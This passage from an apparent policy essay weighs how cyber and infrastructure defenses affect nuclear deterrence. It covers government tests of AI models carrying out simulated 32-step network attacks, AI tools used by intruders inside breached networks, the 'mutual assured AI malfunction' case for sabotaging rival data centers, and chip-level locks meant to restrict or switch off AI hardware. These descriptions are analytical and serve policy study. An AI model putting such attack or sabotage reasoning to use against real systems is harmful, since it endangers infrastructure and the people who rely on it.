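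Opponents may also take defensive preparations as a sign that a country is willing to fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses Kai Quek's example of a government that builds bomb shelters for civilians. The government spends the money immediately and recovers some of its value only if there is a war, so building shelters signals resolve. Better network security is a much weaker signal because it keeps out criminals in peacetime, which saves enough money to cover its cost. It also leaves the country just as exposed to nuclear weapons, which are a far stronger reason for caution than a blackout. A government that also had a missile shield might lose both reasons for caution.

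### What AI does for attackers and defenders

These verdicts assume that hardening works. Whether it does depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how well models carry out cyberattacks on their own. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. With the same computing budget, a leading model from 2024 completed fewer than 2 steps on average, and one from February 2026 completed almost 10. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

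The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, which made it easier to attack than a real one. In tests earlier in the year, models also did much worse at attacking simulated industrial equipment, the kind of target that matters for a power grid. But several stronger models have come out since, so the results are better evidence of how fast models improve than of what they can do now.

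A small gain in reliability can suddenly make long attacks practical. If a model has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps and can't retry, it finishes 19 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it finishes 72 percent of the time. Long attacks also help the defender, because an alarm at any step can stop them. Software that watches a network for strange behavior therefore does not have to catch the intruder at every step.

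Software flaws are harder to fix in infrastructure than in most other systems. Hendrycks and colleagues call the delay in fixing them "patch lag" and say it can last years or decades. A power plant can't always shut down for an update, the company that wrote its software may have gone out of business, and old equipment may work only with old programs. They conclude that AI gives attackers of critical infrastructure the advantage, although they think frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can hold up better.

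Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, since they can compare the old and new versions. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to do this and AI cuts the time to one day:

| System | Days until owner installs the repair | Days exposed before AI | Days exposed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Power company | 300 | 270 | 299 |

The power company's exposure barely changes because it was already exposed for most of the year. AI harms it mainly by enabling more people to exploit the flaw. Faster repairs would help the company far more than faster discovery of new flaws, and AI could speed up repairs by testing whether an update will break old equipment before engineers install it.

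AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to large technology companies and several dozen organizations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. OpenAI gives vetted security workers access to capabilities it restricts for others. A three-month head start would be ample for the browser in the table, but the power company would still be exposed for about seven months after attackers got a similar model.

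Software companies sell the same products in many countries, so the repairs made through early access protect Chinese hospitals as well as American ones if the hospitals install them. But a Chinese official would also notice that American companies had a powerful tool for finding flaws months before anyone in China did, and could not be sure that American intelligence agencies were not using it. Attackers are already using such tools. Blaze Media's opinion column *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026) cites a Google report that a China-linked group ran AI tools inside networks it had broken into, using its victims' own computers.

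If a government uses an AI tool to break into an opponent's nuclear command network, that use fails the test because of its effect, even if the tool also protects hospitals at home. Using the tool against an opponent's power grid is harder to judge. Some command posts and radars depend partly on civilian electricity, so an attack on the grid could weaken the opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the attacker did not intend it.

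### Protected data centers and deterrence by sabotage

The data centers that train advanced AI models are civilian infrastructure too, and the Blaze Media column lists them with water utilities and hospitals among the targets that the administration's cyber strategy is meant to harden. But AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, argue in their paper that protecting the most advanced AI projects would be dangerous.

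They start from the possibility of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that had it alone might be able to find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defense that really worked. Its rivals would lose their ability to retaliate, so they would try to stop the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues list the methods in rising order of severity:

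- spying on the project
- secretly degrading its training runs
- openly attacking its cooling or power supply through computer networks
- bombing the data center or its power plant
- threatening other assets

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which each country holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper compares this to mutual assured destruction and cites the ABM Treaty as a precedent for keeping both sides vulnerable. It argues that governments should agree not to fortify their data centers and should build them far from cities. It also argues that fortification probably wouldn't work. Putting a large data center underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and total spending on the project could reach several hundred billion dollars.

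The test by target does not apply to data centers, which are neither retaliatory forces nor populations. Under the test by effect, protecting a data center does not affect an opponent's ability to retaliate today, but it could later if the project inside produced a way to disarm the opponent. The argument for leaving data centers vulnerable thus depends on a forecast about AI that many people doubt. Patell and Guest call such an advantage "speculative", since it requires reducing the expected harm from nuclear retaliation below a disastrous level. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

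The comparison with the ABM Treaty is also weak because that treaty left cities vulnerable to retaliation, and neither side gained anything by destroying the other's cities early. A data center that might soon produce a decisive weapon is more like a bomber on an open runway, because the rival has to destroy it before it is used. By Schelling's reasoning, leaving such a target vulnerable invites an early attack.

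Hardening could therefore make an attack either less or more likely. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if another country disarmed it and 100 in a nuclear war, and thinks that attacking the data center has a 5 percent chance of starting one. The outcome depends on how likely the attack is to work and how much the rival fears the project:

| Data center | Rival's estimate of the chance of being disarmed | Chance that an attack works | Rival's expected loss if it waits | Rival's expected loss if it attacks |
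|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 10 percent | 90 percent | 10 | 6 |
| Hardened | 10 percent | 40 percent | 10 | 11 |
| Hardened, rival more suspicious | 30 percent | 40 percent | 30 | 23 |

Hardening persuades the rival to wait if its suspicions don't change. If the rival takes the fortification as proof that the owner wants to dominate it, an attack becomes more attractive even though it is less likely to work. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about this second case, and think that even rumors of fortification could cause fear. Their proposal best suits a project that its owner openly describes as a bid for superiority, and is much less suited to ordinary data centers.

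A training run looks much the same from outside whether it will produce a better chatbot or a better weapons designer, and even the developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A rival that sets its threshold for sabotage too low will attack a commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this and propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a facility is following the rules. Training also often goes wrong without sabotage. They see this as useful cover for secret attacks, but a country that blames its setbacks on bad luck will not be deterred by them.

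Their security advice also conflicts with itself. They want AI companies to protect their models from theft by terrorists, but they want rival governments to be able to spy on the same companies, which they say requires little more than an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office messaging program Slack. Fixing such flaws keeps out both terrorists and rival governments. A company could still protect its models from theft while leaving its cooling equipment exposed to attack, but few companies or governments would choose to do that.

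Hardening a power grid can unintentionally protect an AI project, because the data center uses the same electricity. Patell and Guest suggest that Volt Typhoon may already have given China a way to cut power to important American military data centers. Americans would sacrifice a great deal for stability if they left that vulnerability in place, because hospitals on the same grid would also remain exposed. A narrower arrangement would limit or inspect the few data centers that could train the most advanced models and harden everything else.

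### Showing that a system can only defend

Many of these fears would shrink if a country could prove that its defenses had no offensive use. Patell and Guest examine "active shields", which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987. An active shield is a weapon built so that it can fire only in response to an attack or only in certain places.

They set out three conditions that active shields would have to meet before they could reassure anyone. First, opponents would have to be confident that the limits were real, that the owner couldn't remove them, and that it wasn't building unrestricted replacements. Second, the shields would have to make up so much of the owner's arsenal that it couldn't attack with the rest. Third, neither side must be able to fool the shields. An owner might fake an attack to unlock them, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Limits on location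 are easier to make trustworthy, because the weapon only has to determine its own position.

Even a perfect active shield would not solve the problem of missile defense. In the example of A and B, A's interceptors would fire only at incoming missiles, as the rule requires, but would still reduce the retaliation for A's first strike from 100 warheads to about 3.

Patell and Guest also describe a lock that might work better, "automatic degradation", in which a country's own equipment shuts down if the country strikes first. With this lock, A's interceptors would still protect it from a surprise attack, reducing the number of warheads that landed from 400 to 190. If A attacked first, the interceptors would shut down and all 100 retaliating warheads would get through. The defense would then pass the test when judged by its effect, even though it covered cities. But A would have to trust that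 B couldn't forge evidence of a first strike to switch off the interceptors just before attacking, and B would have to trust that A couldn't remove the lock. Patell and Guest present these ideas as exploratory and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

Chips might provide some of the missing proof. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to AI chips that could confirm what the chips had been used for or block certain uses. Countries could inspect the factories and test random samples. They estimate that detailed testing of one device in 1,000 would have about a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

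They suggest that such processors might one day show that a military drone is "configured for defense-only", because its AI would refuse to take part in an attack. They call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. It is unclear whether destroying a missile launcher on enemy territory would count as defense, and in a war the owner might replace the chip. Another country would also have to inspect the drone closely enough to trust it without learning how to defeat it.

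Aarne and Petrie's proposal for data centers is closer to something governments could use. Each group of countries could switch off much of the other's AI computing power through licenses that the chips need to keep running. They describe this as a less explosive version of MAIM, one that would give a lagging country some leverage to ask for a slowdown or a share of the technology. A country could then protect its data centers from bombs, terrorists and hackers without making its rivals feel helpless. But it would have to accept that a rival could shut down much of its AI industry during a crisis, which would be hard for governments that worry about foreign equipment in their power grids.

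Hardware is less useful for proving that a search for software flaws is defensive. A secure chip might confirm that an AI model had examined only the code for American power plants, but a person could write down a flaw the model found and use it against a Chinese plant with the same equipment. Reporting the flaw to the manufacturer is better evidence, because opponents can see the repair and install it themselves.
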